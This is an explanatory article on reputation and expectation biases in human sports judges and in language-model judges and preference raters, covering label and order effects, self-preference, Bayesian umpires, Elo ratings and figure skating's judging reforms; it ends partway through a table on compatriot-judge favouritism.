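# Reputation and expectation biases in human raters and language-model judges

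## What reputation and expectation effects are, and how they are measured

Reputation bias and expectation bias are distortions in subjective scoring. A judge scoring a dive, a skating programme or a page of text usually has some idea beforehand of how good it will be, and that idea can change the score. Expectation bias is a shift in the score caused by any cue about how good the work will be, such as a name, a late place in the running order, an earlier score or a label like "new version". Reputation bias is the type of expectation bias caused by what the judge knows of the performer's or author's past standing.

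Psychologists have studied the problem in sport since at least the 1970s. The world diving federation warns against reputation bias by name. *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions* (2023) reports that the federation also warns against biases from dive order, seeding and conformity, which is a judge's drift towards the marks that other judges give or that the judge expects them to give. Developers of artificial intelligence met the same problem later, because no instrument can measure how good a chatbot's answer is, so a person or a model has to judge it.

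### How judges arrive at a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two kinds of judge that AI developers now use, preference raters and language-model judges. A preference rater is a person who scores AI outputs or picks the better of two. On the team's website, Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models, voted for the reply they preferred, and only then learned which model had written each one. Scoring work without knowing its source is called blind evaluation. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the team also tried language-model judges. A language-model judge is a language model (a program trained to produce text) prompted to score outputs or pick the better of two. In the team's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences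 more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

Human raters and language-model judges can both grade a single answer or make a pairwise comparison, in which they judge which of two outputs is better. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found single-answer scales running from 1–3 up to 0–100, and pairwise formats that allow a tie or distinguish a tie between good answers from a tie between bad ones. Pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single grades can miss small differences and, as Zheng and colleagues point out, may drift when the judge model changes. Developers also train reward models on preference ratings to predict what raters would prefer, then use these reward models to train other models. A bias in the ratings can therefore pass into the models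 trained this way.

Sports judges work from a more detailed rulebook. *Directionality in Aesthetic Judgments and Performance Evaluation* explains that a gymnast's final score is a difficulty score plus an execution score, minus any penalties, and that execution judges start from 10 points and deduct predefined amounts for faults. Many judged sports drop the highest and lowest marks and combine the rest into a trimmed mean. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* notes that such procedures allow for natural variation between judges, but that competitions often do nothing more to deal with bias. Trimming will usually remove most of the effect if one judge in seven adds two points for a favourite, but if all seven add a quarter of a point, the trimmed mean rises by the same amount.

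### Holding the output fixed

Results alone are poor evidence of reputation bias, because famous competitors tend to be good. Salomon and Waguespack, whose work appears in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, ranked Olympic sports by how much they depend on officials' opinions, from track and field to figure skating, and concluded that repeat winners benefit from the subjectivity. The pattern is suggestive, but medal results alone don't show whether a repeat winner was favored by officials or performed best on the day.

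The basic experiment removes this doubt by holding the output fixed, changing only the cue, and comparing the scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, put the idea formally. Let s(x) be the score a judge gives to an input x, and let T be a change to x that leaves its factual content and logic alone. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for the average over many scorings. Any systematic departure from equality is the bias.

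In a study of peer review, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) had researchers review the same economics paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote the paper, according to the team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only Inoua's and 48% of those who saw no name. The anonymous version makes it possible to split the 42-point gap into two effects. Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by 17.

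These reviewers showed a label effect, the change in score when only the stated source of an identical output changes. A style effect is the change in score when wording, length or formatting changes but the substance does not. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of cue on language-model judges. Some cues left the answer unchanged, such as a prefix attributing it to GPT-4 or to the much older and weaker GPT-2. Others required another model to rewrite the prose or insert citations. For one judge, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the GPT-2 prefix lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, while the GPT-4 prefix had almost no effect. An experimenter who compared only the two prefixes would have mistaken the GPT-2 penalty for a GPT-4 bonus.

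Style effects are harder to measure, since a rewritten answer may really be better or worse. Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid this problem using 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list and placed the rephrased copy before the original, which made the answer longer without adding anything new. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Subtler edits could change an answer's quality, so they need to be checked. Xu and colleagues had people confirm that the rewritten prose kept the rated quality of the answers.

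Self-preference is a language-model judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. The effect of a label is hard to separate from that of style, because a judge may favour its own text because it is told whose text it is, because the phrasing is familiar, or because the text is better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the sets on a seven-point scale, with prompts that described each set, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The judges scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher, while the true source made a difference of 0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from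 zero. Compared with their earlier blind scores, six of the ten judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

The test also has a pairwise version, in which the experimenter shows the same two answers twice, swaps their labels the second time, and measures how far the verdicts move. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" moved GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing by 16 percentage points towards the piece labelled "2025". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compares blind and labelled verdicts on two summaries from the same language model, with one falsely labelled as the work of an older machine-learning method. With an ordinary prompt, between 29% and 51% of the probability shifted to the summary the labels favoured, depending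 on the judge, and none shifted the other way.

The fixed-output test has several limitations. Its result is usually an average, which can hide effects on individual texts. A label that adds a point to half the texts and takes a point from the other half has an average effect of zero. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an experiment with 90 texts in which only the author label in the filename varied, found a small persistent preference for human authors over language models, as well as shifts specific to particular texts that were often larger. The test also doesn't show whether the blind score was right, since a judge who ignores names can still give high scores to text that is confident but wrong. Finally, the experimenter's label is usually explicit, while Chae and colleagues acknowledge that information about authorship is often implicit or missing in ordinary use, so the size of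 an effect in the laboratory is an uncertain guide to its size elsewhere.

### Encoding and evaluation

It is also hard to tell from a changed score where in the judging process the change occurred. *Sports performance judgments from a social cognitive perspective* (Plessner and Haar, 2006) divides that process into perception, encoding, memory and the integration of information. Two stages matter here. In encoding, the judge perceives and registers what the athlete did, such as a double somersault with bent knees. In evaluation, the judge gives it a mark. A judge who expects a fine routine may miss the bent knees, or may see them and deduct less than the rules require.

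In *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, Plessner (1999) had 48 gymnastics judges score videotaped routines from a men's team competition, with the target routines appearing either first or fifth in the team's order. Teams usually send their stronger gymnasts later, so a later position implies a better routine. Position affected the scores, but the effect depended on how difficult the judging task was. Plessner traced it partly to biased encoding of single elements and partly to judges' rules of thumb. Figure skating may differ, since *The name game*, a University of Ottawa thesis, found that skaters' reputations affected their marks but not the detection of errors.

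Slow-motion replay can correct a judge who missed an error, but not one who saw the error and forgave it. Similarly, fact-checking tools help a person rating a chatbot who overlooked a false statement because a trusted company's model made it, but they help much less if the rater noticed the error and considered it minor.

### When prior knowledge is rational

The influence of expectation is not always a mistake, and baseball umpires are the best evidence of this. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire is supposed to judge the pitch only by its location, calling a strike if it passes through an imaginary box over home plate and a ball if it doesn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?* (Green and Daniels, 2014) analysed over one million calls and found that the number of balls and strikes already called also affected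 the umpire's decision. With two strikes against the batter, the probability of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the box.

Green explained the logic to Knowledge at Wharton. A pitch arrives at over 90 miles an hour, and the umpire cannot see exactly where it crossed. With three balls and no strikes, the pitcher is probably aiming for the zone, so a doubtful pitch was probably in it. With two strikes, a batter who doesn't swing has probably seen that the pitch was outside the zone. Umpires who rely on such expectations make more correct calls, but their strike zone changes with the count. *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017) quotes a later paper in which Green and Daniels concluded that umpires combine expectation and observation approximately according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating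 beliefs on evidence.

How far does this excuse a judge who knows the athletes? Suppose two performances both look like 7.0. One performer's past average is 8 and the other's is 6, and the judge gives the past a weight of one quarter. The marks are then

0.75 × 7.0 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.25

0.75 × 7.0 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.75

and half a point separates two performances that the judge could not tell apart.

These figures may well estimate ability better than two marks of 7.0 would. Let V be the variance that expresses uncertainty about a performer's present ability, given the past average, and let N be the variance of a single observed performance around that ability. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives the past average a weight of N/(N + V), which equals one quarter when N is a third of V. A coach picking a team for next season should weigh past results this way, because a single 7.0 could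 come from a weak performer on a good day or a strong one on a bad day. But a competition mark is supposed to record how well the performer did that day, so a judge who moves it toward the past average is estimating ability instead of marking the performance.

The umpires show that this reply is incomplete, since where perception is poor, prior knowledge can improve the judgement of the very event in question. There is a further objection, however, and it holds even then. Somebody usually combines the mark with other evidence that already contains the past. Suppose that a selection committee averages each performer's past record with today's mark, giving them equal weight:

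| | Past average | Combined, if today's mark is 7.0 | Combined, if the judge adds prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger record | 8 | 7.50 | 7.625 |
| Weaker record | 6 | 6.50 | 6.375 |
| Gap | 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The committee meant the old two-point difference to count for one point, but it counts for one and a quarter because past success is included in the record and again in the mark.

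A panel gives the past too much weight if each judge uses the weight that would be right for one judge working alone. In the case most favourable to the judge, N consists entirely of independent errors of perception, and a lone judge would be right to give the past a weight of one quarter. Seven judges together perceive far more than one, so the correct weight for the panel as a whole falls to 1/(1 + 3 × 7), or about 4.5%. But if each judge applies a quarter, the panel's average does too, which is more than five times too much.

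Figure skating competitions have two stages, and the final result adds the scores from both. The skating order in the second stage reveals how the skaters did in the first. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, showed that judges rely on the earlier scores despite explicit instructions not to, and that the resulting rankings are biased and inefficient. A similar problem arises in forensic science. A fingerprint examiner who has heard that the DNA matched may be right more often, but a court that then weighs the fingerprint report alongside the DNA report counts the DNA evidence twice. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, use such cases to argue against the principle that one should use all the relevant information when drawing an inference. Their conclusion seems correct for a judge whose mark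 is one input among several.

### From votes to ratings

Pairwise votes on AI models go through a similar process of combination. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns every competitor a strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

An analyst fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Leaderboards commonly convert the strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which a rating gap of d points in A's favour means

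P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Solving for d gives d = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose two equally good models should each win half the votes, but a cue such as a famous name raises one model's share to 55%. Its odds of winning become 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and the rating difference d is 400 × 0.087, or about 35 Elo points. The same 35 points would raise a model that would otherwise win 75% of its contests to about 79%, because they multiply the odds by 1.22 whatever the starting odds.

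If the cue accompanies a model in every contest, the analyst cannot tell from the votes alone whether the 35 points come from the cue or from real strength, because a model 35 points better would have produced the same wins and losses. Collecting more votes only narrows the margin of error around the inflated rating. To separate the two, the analyst has to hide the cue, vary it independently of the model, or add a term for it to the formula, as the Arena leaderboard does for style.

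## Skating judges and the athletes they know

In her 2001 master's thesis, *The name game*, Leanne Findlay separated the effect of a skater's reputation from that of her skating. Judges watched fourteen women's short programmes, the first stage of a competition, in which skaters must perform a prescribed set of jumps, spins and steps. Some judges had heard of a given skater and others had not, so Findlay could compare the marks the two groups gave the same performance. She and her supervisor, the cognitive researcher Diane Ste-Marie, published a journal paper on the subject in 2004.

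The judges identified the elements and deducted marks for errors, which Findlay treated as encoding. They also evaluated the programme, giving a technical base mark, a technical merit mark and an artistic impression mark. Under the rules of the time, since replaced, each judge's marks produced a ranking of the skaters.

Skaters placed higher with judges who knew them (t = 2.43, p < 0.05) and received higher base, technical merit and artistic marks from them. Neither the deductions nor the percentage of elements that judges identified correctly differed significantly, so the advantage seems to have come from a more generous base mark rather than from judges missing mistakes or deducting less for them.

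The placement result is more informative than the higher marks because a lenient judge can give everyone high marks but cannot improve everyone's place. One judge's places for fourteen skaters always average 7.5, so the skaters a judge knew could place higher only if that judge placed others lower.

The t value of 2.43 is the average shift in placing divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly the shift stands out from chance, not how many places it covers. If Findlay compared each of the fourteen skaters' average place among judges who knew her with her average place among judges who did not, the standardised effect is 2.43/√14, or 0.65. The average shift was then about two thirds of the standard deviation of the shifts, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about a ninth of the observed shift to almost twice that shift. This is reasonable evidence that being known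 to a judge helped a skater, but poor evidence of how much it helped.

The same arithmetic weakens the finding that reputation did not affect encoding. If reputation also changed the deductions, with a standardised effect half as large as the one on placement, a test on fourteen skaters would detect it only about one time in five. The claim that reputation affects evaluation is therefore better supported than the claim that it does not affect perception.

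A judge who knows a skater may have a high opinion of her, but may also have seen her programme before, and familiar choreography may be easier to appreciate. *The Issue of Unconscious Bias in Referee Decisions* summarises the 2004 paper as a finding about Canadian skaters with positive reputations. Skaters whom the judges knew to be mediocre would make a useful comparison. If reputation is responsible, they should place lower with judges who know them than with judges who don't, whereas familiarity alone should still help them.

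*Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* describes a more recent experiment in which judges and skaters scored jumps on video. Both groups erred by about one point on average, and both were less accurate on a video of the world's top-ranked skaters. The researchers suspected reputation bias, but the other jumps were by different skaters, so the top skaters' jumps may just have been harder to score.

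### A gymnast's place in the team

Psychologists had already found that judges could form expectations without knowing anyone's name, because gymnastics teams saved their best for last. For a study he published with Ansorge in 1975, Scheer videotaped the 1973 meet of the Big Eight, a college athletic conference, and made two sets of tapes, according to Sports Illustrated's *A gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984). One set kept the original order, and the other swapped the first and fourth gymnasts in each team (Tran, 2004, *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"*). Nationally certified judges scored whoever appeared fourth significantly higher than whoever appeared first. Because both sets showed the same routines, the gymnasts' ability cannot explain the gap.

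The swap leaves two explanations open. Judges may have expected less of whoever came first, or held back high marks in case somebody better came later. Don Peters, the American head coach at the 1984 Olympics, gave Tran the second explanation and proposed capping the first gymnast's score at, for example, 9.5, to leave the judges room to rank the others. This seems a poor remedy, because a first gymnast who deserved a 9.8 would lose any chance of getting it.

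Plessner traced part of the team-order bias to encoding, where Findlay found no bias, and explained it with schemas, the organized prior knowledge that people use to interpret what they see. *Interim Rank Biases of Subjective Performance Evaluation in Contests* (Mitsuhashi and Min, 2017) describes schemas as filters that direct attention and fill in missing information, especially when people have little mental capacity to spare. A gymnastics judge has to watch a fast sequence of elements while counting faults. A judge who isn't sure whether the knees were bent may decide based on the belief that this is one of the team's best gymnasts. This fits Plessner's finding that the effect of position depended on how difficult the judging task was.

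Skating may differ from gymnastics partly because skaters in the short programme all perform the same prescribed elements, so the judge knows what to look for. The way judges build the mark probably matters more. A gymnastics execution mark consists almost entirely of deductions, so an expectation can hardly change the mark without changing the faults that the judge records. The skating judges in Findlay's study could make the same deductions for everyone and still favour a skater through the base mark or the artistic mark. Alternatively, the two sports may not differ at all, and Findlay's sample may have been too small to reveal an effect on encoding.

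### Memory of an earlier attempt

Ste-Marie's experiments on gymnastics provide stronger evidence that past performances can affect judges' perception. As Tran reports, she showed fifteen judges a video of gymnastics moves and asked them whether each contained an error of form. A second video repeated some of the moves but reversed whether they contained an error. Judges were more likely to see an error in a correct move if the first video had shown that move with an error. The judges did not remember having judged the move before, and the bias was still present when Ste-Marie brought judges back a week later.

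Ste-Marie, Valiquette and Taylor (2001), in *Memory-Influenced Biases in Gymnastic Judging Occur Across Different Prior Processing Conditions*, found that the bias did not depend on judges processing the earlier performance in one particular way. Judges often see gymnasts warm up, so a gymnast who falls out of position then may lose marks for it later, even if the judge was not scoring at the time and has forgotten the mistake. Ste-Marie also thought that performances in Olympic qualifying rounds could bias judges in the finals.

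Judges cannot correct for memories they are not aware of, so warnings are unlikely to help much. Ste-Marie suggested, but did not test, rotating judges between events at competitions that last several days. A judge who watched a gymnast's vault in qualifying would then mark the same gymnast's beam routine in the final, with no memory of an earlier attempt at it. Rotation should reduce the effect of remembering particular moves, but the beam judge will still know who won the vault. Judges could also still form memories while watching warm-ups immediately before the event, which organisers could prevent only by keeping them away.

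The bias Ste-Marie found is small, as Tran notes, but so are the margins in gymnastics. Paul Hamm won the men's all-around title at the 2004 Olympics by 0.012 points.

### From the short programme to the free skate

Real competitions rarely let judges with different information score the same performance, so field studies have to look for situations that come close. One is the free skate, the second stage of a figure skating competition. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026), a study of national bias, explains that skaters start this stage in reverse order of their results in the first. Some competitions follow the results exactly, so the starting order reveals every skater's earlier place. Others divide the skaters into groups by result and draw lots within each group, which reveals only the group each skater was in.

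Courty used these rules in a regression discontinuity design, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If the best six skaters after the short programme form the last group, the skaters in sixth and seventh place skate in different groups, even though only a fraction of a point may separate them. On average they should be about equally good, so a jump in free-skate marks at the boundary points to an effect of the group rather than of ability. Courty found that judges relied on earlier results, and that this did the most damage when the skating order gave only coarse information.

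A small calculation shows why coarse information does more harm. Suppose the skater in sixth place scored 70.2 in the short programme and the skater in seventh scored 70.0, while their groups averaged 78 and 64. Both then skate equally well, and each judge gives a weight of one tenth to the score he or she expected from the earlier result. If the judge knows the individual scores, the two marks differ by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 points. If the judge knows only the groups, they differ by 0.1 × 14, or 1.4 points, and the seventh skater gets a lower mark because of the weaker skaters in her group.

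Skaters in the last group may also perform differently because of a more excited crowd or greater pressure, and a comparison at the cut-off includes any such effect. Start order can also give judges information about the skaters before anyone has skated. According to *Taste or Strategy?*, some competitions set the short programme's start order by world standing, with higher-ranked skaters starting later.

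Mitsuhashi and Min used a different method to look for the influence of short-programme results. They analysed 884 free skates by 155 skaters at 60 major competitions between 2006 and 2013, excluding the leaders after the short programme and everyone below ninth place. Their main measure was the component score, which covers qualities such as choreography and interpretation. Judges gave these marks from memory at the end of the programme, whereas they could usually check individual jumps and spins on video. Mitsuhashi and Min proposed that judges expect a weak performance from a skater who is too far behind the next-highest rival to catch up, or whose nearest pursuer is close.

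With the score for jumps, spins and other elements held constant, the component score fell by 0.07 points for each point that separated the skater from the rival above. It rose by 0.12 points for each point of lead over the rival below. Both effects are very small, since widening either gap by one standard deviation changed the score by about 0.2 points, and the average component score was 60.

These effects may come from the skating rather than the judging. Skaters with a safer lead over the rival below also got higher scores for their elements, so they may have skated better under less pressure. Mitsuhashi and Min acknowledged this. The effect of the gap to the rival above also disappeared when they measured it over two rivals instead of one.

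One of their control variables bears more directly on whether judges favour skaters they know. For each skater, the researchers calculated the average number of times the judges on the panel had marked him or her before. One more previous encounter was associated with a component score 0.68 points higher, which makes familiarity a much better predictor than the gaps between rivals. Skill may explain some of this association, since skaters who return to major competitions year after year tend to be good at things the element score misses, so the result doesn't necessarily replicate Findlay's on a larger scale. The number of encounters was closely correlated with experience (a correlation of 0.78), and although the researchers controlled for experience, they probably didn't control for everything that comes with it.

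Mitsuhashi and Min recommended that organisers who want unbiased scores not disclose interim rankings. In skating, turning off the scoreboard would not be enough, because the start order would still reveal the ranking. Organisers would have to draw a new order for the free skate, and preferably use judges who had not seen the short programme. They would also lose the suspense of having the leaders skate last. Someone using a language-model judge can similarly leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

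### Repeat winners at the Olympics

If judges carry reputations from one stage to the next, they may also carry them from one Olympics to the next. Salomon and Waguespack's 2016 study in *Management Science* covered 42 sports and 208 countries over the Games from 1896 to 2008. According to NYU Stern, success was far more persistent in the more subjective sports, but a country with a long tradition of coaching figure skaters may keep winning because of the coaching.

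Boxing allowed a comparison within one sport, because judges award wins on points but have little to decide in a knockout. Salomon and Waguespack found that boxers with the advantage of reputation were more likely to win on points than by knockout. This result makes reputation bias more plausible but does not prove it. Points wins could be more common for all boxers, so the useful test is whether reputation raises the chance of a points win by more than it raises the chance of a knockout. Even if it does, the best boxers might owe their records to a careful style that wins rounds without ending fights.

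*Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* found no statistically significant bias in favour of players with higher standing. It examined 250 situations in which a referee could have called a foul by the attacking side (an offensive foul). Referees called the foul in 15% of the 39 cases where the attacker had much higher standing than the defender, and in 20% of the 15 cases where the defender had much higher standing. With so few cases, the study could have missed a considerable bias in favour of stars.

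### When lots decide the order

The best evidence against order effects comes from elite gymnastics. In the year after an Olympics, the World Championships have no team competition, and gymnasts perform in an order drawn by lot. Kurt Rotthoff analysed 1,239 routines from the 2013 championships in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*. Gymnasts who performed later seemed to get better execution scores, but the advantage disappeared once Rotthoff accounted for the difficulty of the routines.

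There was good reason to expect early gymnasts to receive lower scores. If a hundred gymnasts perform in random order, the first has only a one in a hundred chance of being the best. The execution score cannot go above 10, so a judge who gives the first gymnast 9.9 has almost no room to score better performances higher. In earlier work on the 2009 championships, Rotthoff had found that gymnasts in the first session of the day did receive lower scores. He suggested that the effect might have been absent in 2013 because judges had heard about such findings and changed their behaviour, or simply by chance.

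*Start order and medal outcomes* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) covers a larger number of competitions, with 580 appearances in men's apparatus finals at three Olympics and nine World Championships, all with random start orders. Start order had no significant correlation with final ranking on any of the six apparatuses. When the researchers split each final into early and late halves, only the pommel horse showed a significant difference, with 23 medals for late starters and 13 for early ones. With six independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be significant even if start order has no effect. Early starters won more medals than late starters on the rings (22 to 14) and over all six apparatuses (112 to 106). Helder, in a student thesis on women's apparatus finals, also found no order bias, but pointed out that effects in opposite directions could cancel out.

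These results do not contradict Scheer and Plessner. Their judges believed that coaches had chosen the order, so they had reason to expect a good routine from a gymnast who went late. A judge who knows the order was drawn at random has no reason to expect more of the last gymnast than of the first. The studies of random orders do count against the idea that judges always hold back marks for later performers, because they would do that whether a coach or a draw set the order. In elite gymnastics, at least, much of the old advantage of going late probably came from judges expecting more of the gymnasts whom coaches had placed late.

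The results also don't show that elite judges ignore reputation. In the simplest version of Rotthoff's analysis, gymnasts from leading countries got higher execution scores than others. Among women, those from leading countries also gained more from attempting difficult routines. These gymnasts may have deserved their higher scores, since leading countries presumably train their gymnasts well, and a random start order doesn't separate the effect of a gymnast's skill from that of her country's reputation.

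*Reliability of Judging in DanceSport* cites research in which skaters who performed later in the first round got better scores in both rounds. Where organisers arrange the first round by world standing, the later skaters should be better anyway. But the article also suggests that judges are unsure how to mark the first few performers and cautiously give them marks from the middle of the scale. Drawing the start order at random gives every athlete the same chance of a favourable position but leaves the bias in place, as The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* points out.

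### Showing judges the range first

Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, tested a remedy for this early caution. Their explanation begins with a formula from the psychologist Allen Parducci, who proposed that people judge things partly by their position in a range. If S is the judge's impression of a performance, the range value is

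R = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_min and S_max are the worst and best performances in the series. A judge who has seen one performance cannot use the formula, because the best and the worst are the same and the denominator is zero. Giving the first athlete the top grade is risky, since a better one may follow and would have to get the same grade. An average grade is safer. The judge therefore avoids both ends of the scale until the range becomes clear, and this harms excellent athletes who appear early while helping poor ones.

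The experiment used 57 handball coaches and videos from a real talent test for children under twelve. Each coach graded twenty performances, either of a dribbling course or of a short floor exercise, on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Half the conditions began with a preview of the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. The order of the twenty videos was random for every coach, so the best and worst children were as likely to appear early as late. The results show how often the coaches used the grades 1.0 and 5.0:

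| Test | Preview | Videos 1–10 | Videos 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | No | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Dribbling | Yes | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Floor exercise | No | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Floor exercise | Yes | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Coaches who had no preview rarely used the extreme grades in the first half, while those who had one used them about equally often in both halves. The difference between the two groups was significant for both tests in the first ten videos but no longer in the second ten, as one would expect if the coaches without a preview had by then learned the range for themselves.

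These percentages are based on small counts. In the dribbling test, coaches without a preview gave two extreme grades in their first 150 judgements, while those with one gave eleven. When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades, the early caution remained in the dribbling test but disappeared in the floor exercise. They had predicted that coaches would avoid only the very ends of the scale, so this does not refute the theory, but it does limit the practical benefit. More importantly, the analysis did not check whether the extreme grades went to the right children, so it cannot show whether the less cautious coaches were more accurate.

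A preview also depends on last year's best and worst being similar to this year's. It has no obvious effect on reputation bias, since a judge who knows the full range can still place a famous athlete too high in it.

Another option is to let judges see everyone before they grade anyone. Unkelbach, Fasold and colleagues tried this in 2012 with a series of oral examinations, and examiners no longer avoided extreme grades early on. But the method only suits short series, and some skating competitions have more than forty entrants. The judge has to remember every performance, and those at the beginning or end may be easiest to recall.

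## Figure skating's judging reforms from 2002 to 2026

The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, overhauled its judging system after a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. It wanted to stop judges from making deals and favouring skaters from their own countries, not to reduce reputation bias. But favouring a compatriot and favouring a champion both require the freedom to give marks that the skating doesn't justify, so the reforms are informative about both biases.

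*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) describes the old system. From about 1900, each judge gave a mark between 0.0 and 6.0 for technical merit and another for artistic impression. Each judge's totals determined that judge's ranking of the skaters, and a skater's median rank decided her place. If five of nine judges ranked her first, she won, even if the other four ranked her last. A bare majority could therefore decide the winner, while a dishonest minority had little influence.

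At the 1998 Olympics, a judge secretly taped a colleague, Yuri Balkov, saying how he planned to rank the contestants. In 2002, five judges allegedly agreed beforehand to put a Russian pair first, and the Russians won although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said at first that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dance, but she later retracted this.

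### What the ISU changed

In the 2002/03 season, the ISU stopped disclosing which judge had given which mark and began choosing at random which judges' marks would count. Secrecy was supposed to protect judges from outside pressure and let them break a corrupt promise without anyone knowing. The random draw made a winning coalition harder to assemble. If twelve judges mark and the draw removes three, a coalition needs eight members to be certain of supplying five of the nine remaining marks.

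The draw also added noise. Zitzewitz cites John Emerson's calculation that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have changed places if every judge's marks had counted.

A new scoring system followed, first at the 2003/04 Grand Prix events and a year later at all events. Instead of one technical mark, a skater now receives a score for each element, such as a jump, spin or lift. Every element has a base value set in advance, and judges grade only how well the skater performed it, originally from −3 to +3 and since 2018/19 from −5 to +5. The fixed values were meant to limit judges' discretion, since a judge can no longer treat a favourite's triple jump as worth more than a rival's.

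A technical panel, separate from the judges, decides which elements the skater performed. According to the ISU's *Figure Skating Judging System*, the panel's three members come from different countries and use slow-motion replay. The judges therefore can't overlook that a planned triple jump became a double.

Component marks replaced the artistic mark. Judges originally gave five, each out of 10 in quarter-point steps, and since 2022/23 they have given three, for composition, presentation and skating skills. Cheng and Gonzalez, in *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together*, cite a 2003 ISU document according to which the new system was meant to prevent "jumping contests". A skater with fine choreography and modest jumps was supposed to have a chance.

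Finally, the ISU replaced the median rank with a trimmed mean, calculated separately for each element and each component. A mean reflects the size of the gap between skaters as well as their order, so one extreme mark can distort it. Dropping the highest and lowest marks limits this distortion.

### One biased judge, or nine

Suppose that nine judges give a skater the following marks for composition:

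8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75, 9.00

The table shows what happens if one of the judges who gave 8.50 favours the skater, or if they all do.

| | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original marks | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| One judge adds 1.00 | 8.61 | 8.57 |
| One judge adds 0.25 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
| All nine judges add 0.25 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

The single judge's extra point raises the result by only 0.07. Averaging the nine marks accounts for most of the reduction, since it would limit the increase to 0.11 even without trimming. When the judge adds only a quarter point, trimming slightly increases the effect on the result, because the inflated mark is not extreme enough to drop and counts for one seventh of the result instead of one ninth.

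This holds more generally. Let a judge add a very small bonus b, and suppose that this judge's mark is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the nine. Seven times out of nine it stays in and adds b/7, and otherwise it adds nothing. The average effect is

7/9 × b/7 = b/9

which is exactly what the plain mean gives. *Taste or Strategy?* likewise found that trimming a nine-judge panel removes only a small part of a national bias of typical size.

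If all twelve judges add a quarter point for a famous skater, neither trimming the scores nor randomly selecting nine of the judges will remove it, because every score includes the same quarter point. Secrecy wouldn't help either, because it makes it easier for a judge to break a deal, and these judges haven't made one.

### Favouritism under secrecy

Before 2002, a researcher could look for national favouritism by comparing a judge's mark for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance. Secrecy made this impossible, so Zitzewitz compared skaters with themselves. The same skater sometimes performs for a panel that includes a judge from her country and sometimes for one that doesn't. His model was

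s = b·j + a + n + e

where s is the score for a performance, a is the skater's usual level, n is the leniency of the judging in that round, and e is everything else. The variable j is 1 if the skater has a compatriot on the panel and 0 otherwise, so b is the average benefit of having one. It includes both the compatriot's own generosity and any extra generosity from the other judges.

| Judging system | Seasons | Performances | Benefit of a compatriot judge | In standard deviations of skaters' scores |
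|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old marks, judges named | 2000–02 | 2,976 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Old marks, secret | 2002–04 | 3,678 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| New marks, secret | 2003–09 | 15,159 | 0.612 | 0.051 |

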